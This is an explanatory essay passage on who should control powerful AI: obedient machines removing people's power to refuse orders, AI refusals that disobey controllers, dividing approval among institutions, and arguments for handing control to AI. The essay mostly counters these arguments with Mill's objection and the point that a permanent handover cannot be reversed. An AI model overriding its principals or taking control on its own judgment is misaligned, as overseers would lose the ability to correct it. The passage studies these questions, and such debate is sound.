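Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite unit refused to storm the parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. If obedient machines could do the work of soldiers, police and officials, these people could lose the power to block an order by refusing it, just as workers could lose the power to strike. A small group might then rule without anyone else's consent.

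Developers already train AI to refuse some orders. Keep the Future Human points out that ChatGPT won't design a poison for an OpenAI employee any more than for a customer. Such refusals protect outsiders, but they also mean a machine sometimes disobeys the people who are supposed to control it. If it also refused to help its owner seize power, most citizens would be safer and its owner would have less control. People therefore can't ask for as much human control as possible without deciding which humans should have it.

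One solution is to divide control among several people or institutions, as constitutions do. For example, a powerful system might need approval from a company, a court and an independent evaluator before it could act on a large scale. This would make abuse harder, but it would also slow decisions, which competitors might exploit. Amodei's embedded evaluators are a small step in this direction, since they can report what a company does but can't overrule it.

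### Could it be right to hand over control?

Some people think humans should eventually give up control willingly. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award, argued in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for AI to succeed them instead of resisting it. On this view, intelligent machines would be humanity's descendants, and parents don't try to control their children for ever. But parents usually expect to live safely alongside their grown-up children. They also know from their own childhood roughly what kind of being they are raising, and nobody has comparable knowledge of an AI.

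Another argument is that machines might govern better than people. Human governments start wars and neglect problems that take decades to appear. If people value control only because it protects their other interests, they should hand it to any system that would protect those interests more reliably. Parliaments already do this in a similar way when they let a central bank set interest rates, because they expect it to make better decisions than politicians facing an election.

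John Stuart Mill answered an early form of this argument in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He imagined a perfectly good and wise despot and objected that the people under such a ruler would become passive, since their opinions about public affairs would make no difference. People whose every need was met by a superintelligence could be in the same position. Some might not mind, but anyone who thinks that making one's own decisions is part of a good life has a reason to keep some control, even if that leads to worse decisions.

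The example of the central bank also depends on parliament being able to change the law. If people could take control back from an AI, they could try the arrangement in one field and end it if the results were bad. Handing over control permanently would require far more confidence, because neither the people who made a mistake nor their descendants could correct it. Aguirre allows that people might one day build AI systems that act as "wise and powerful benefactors". He says humanity as a whole should make that decision, and only after it has the scientific knowledge and institutions to do so safely.
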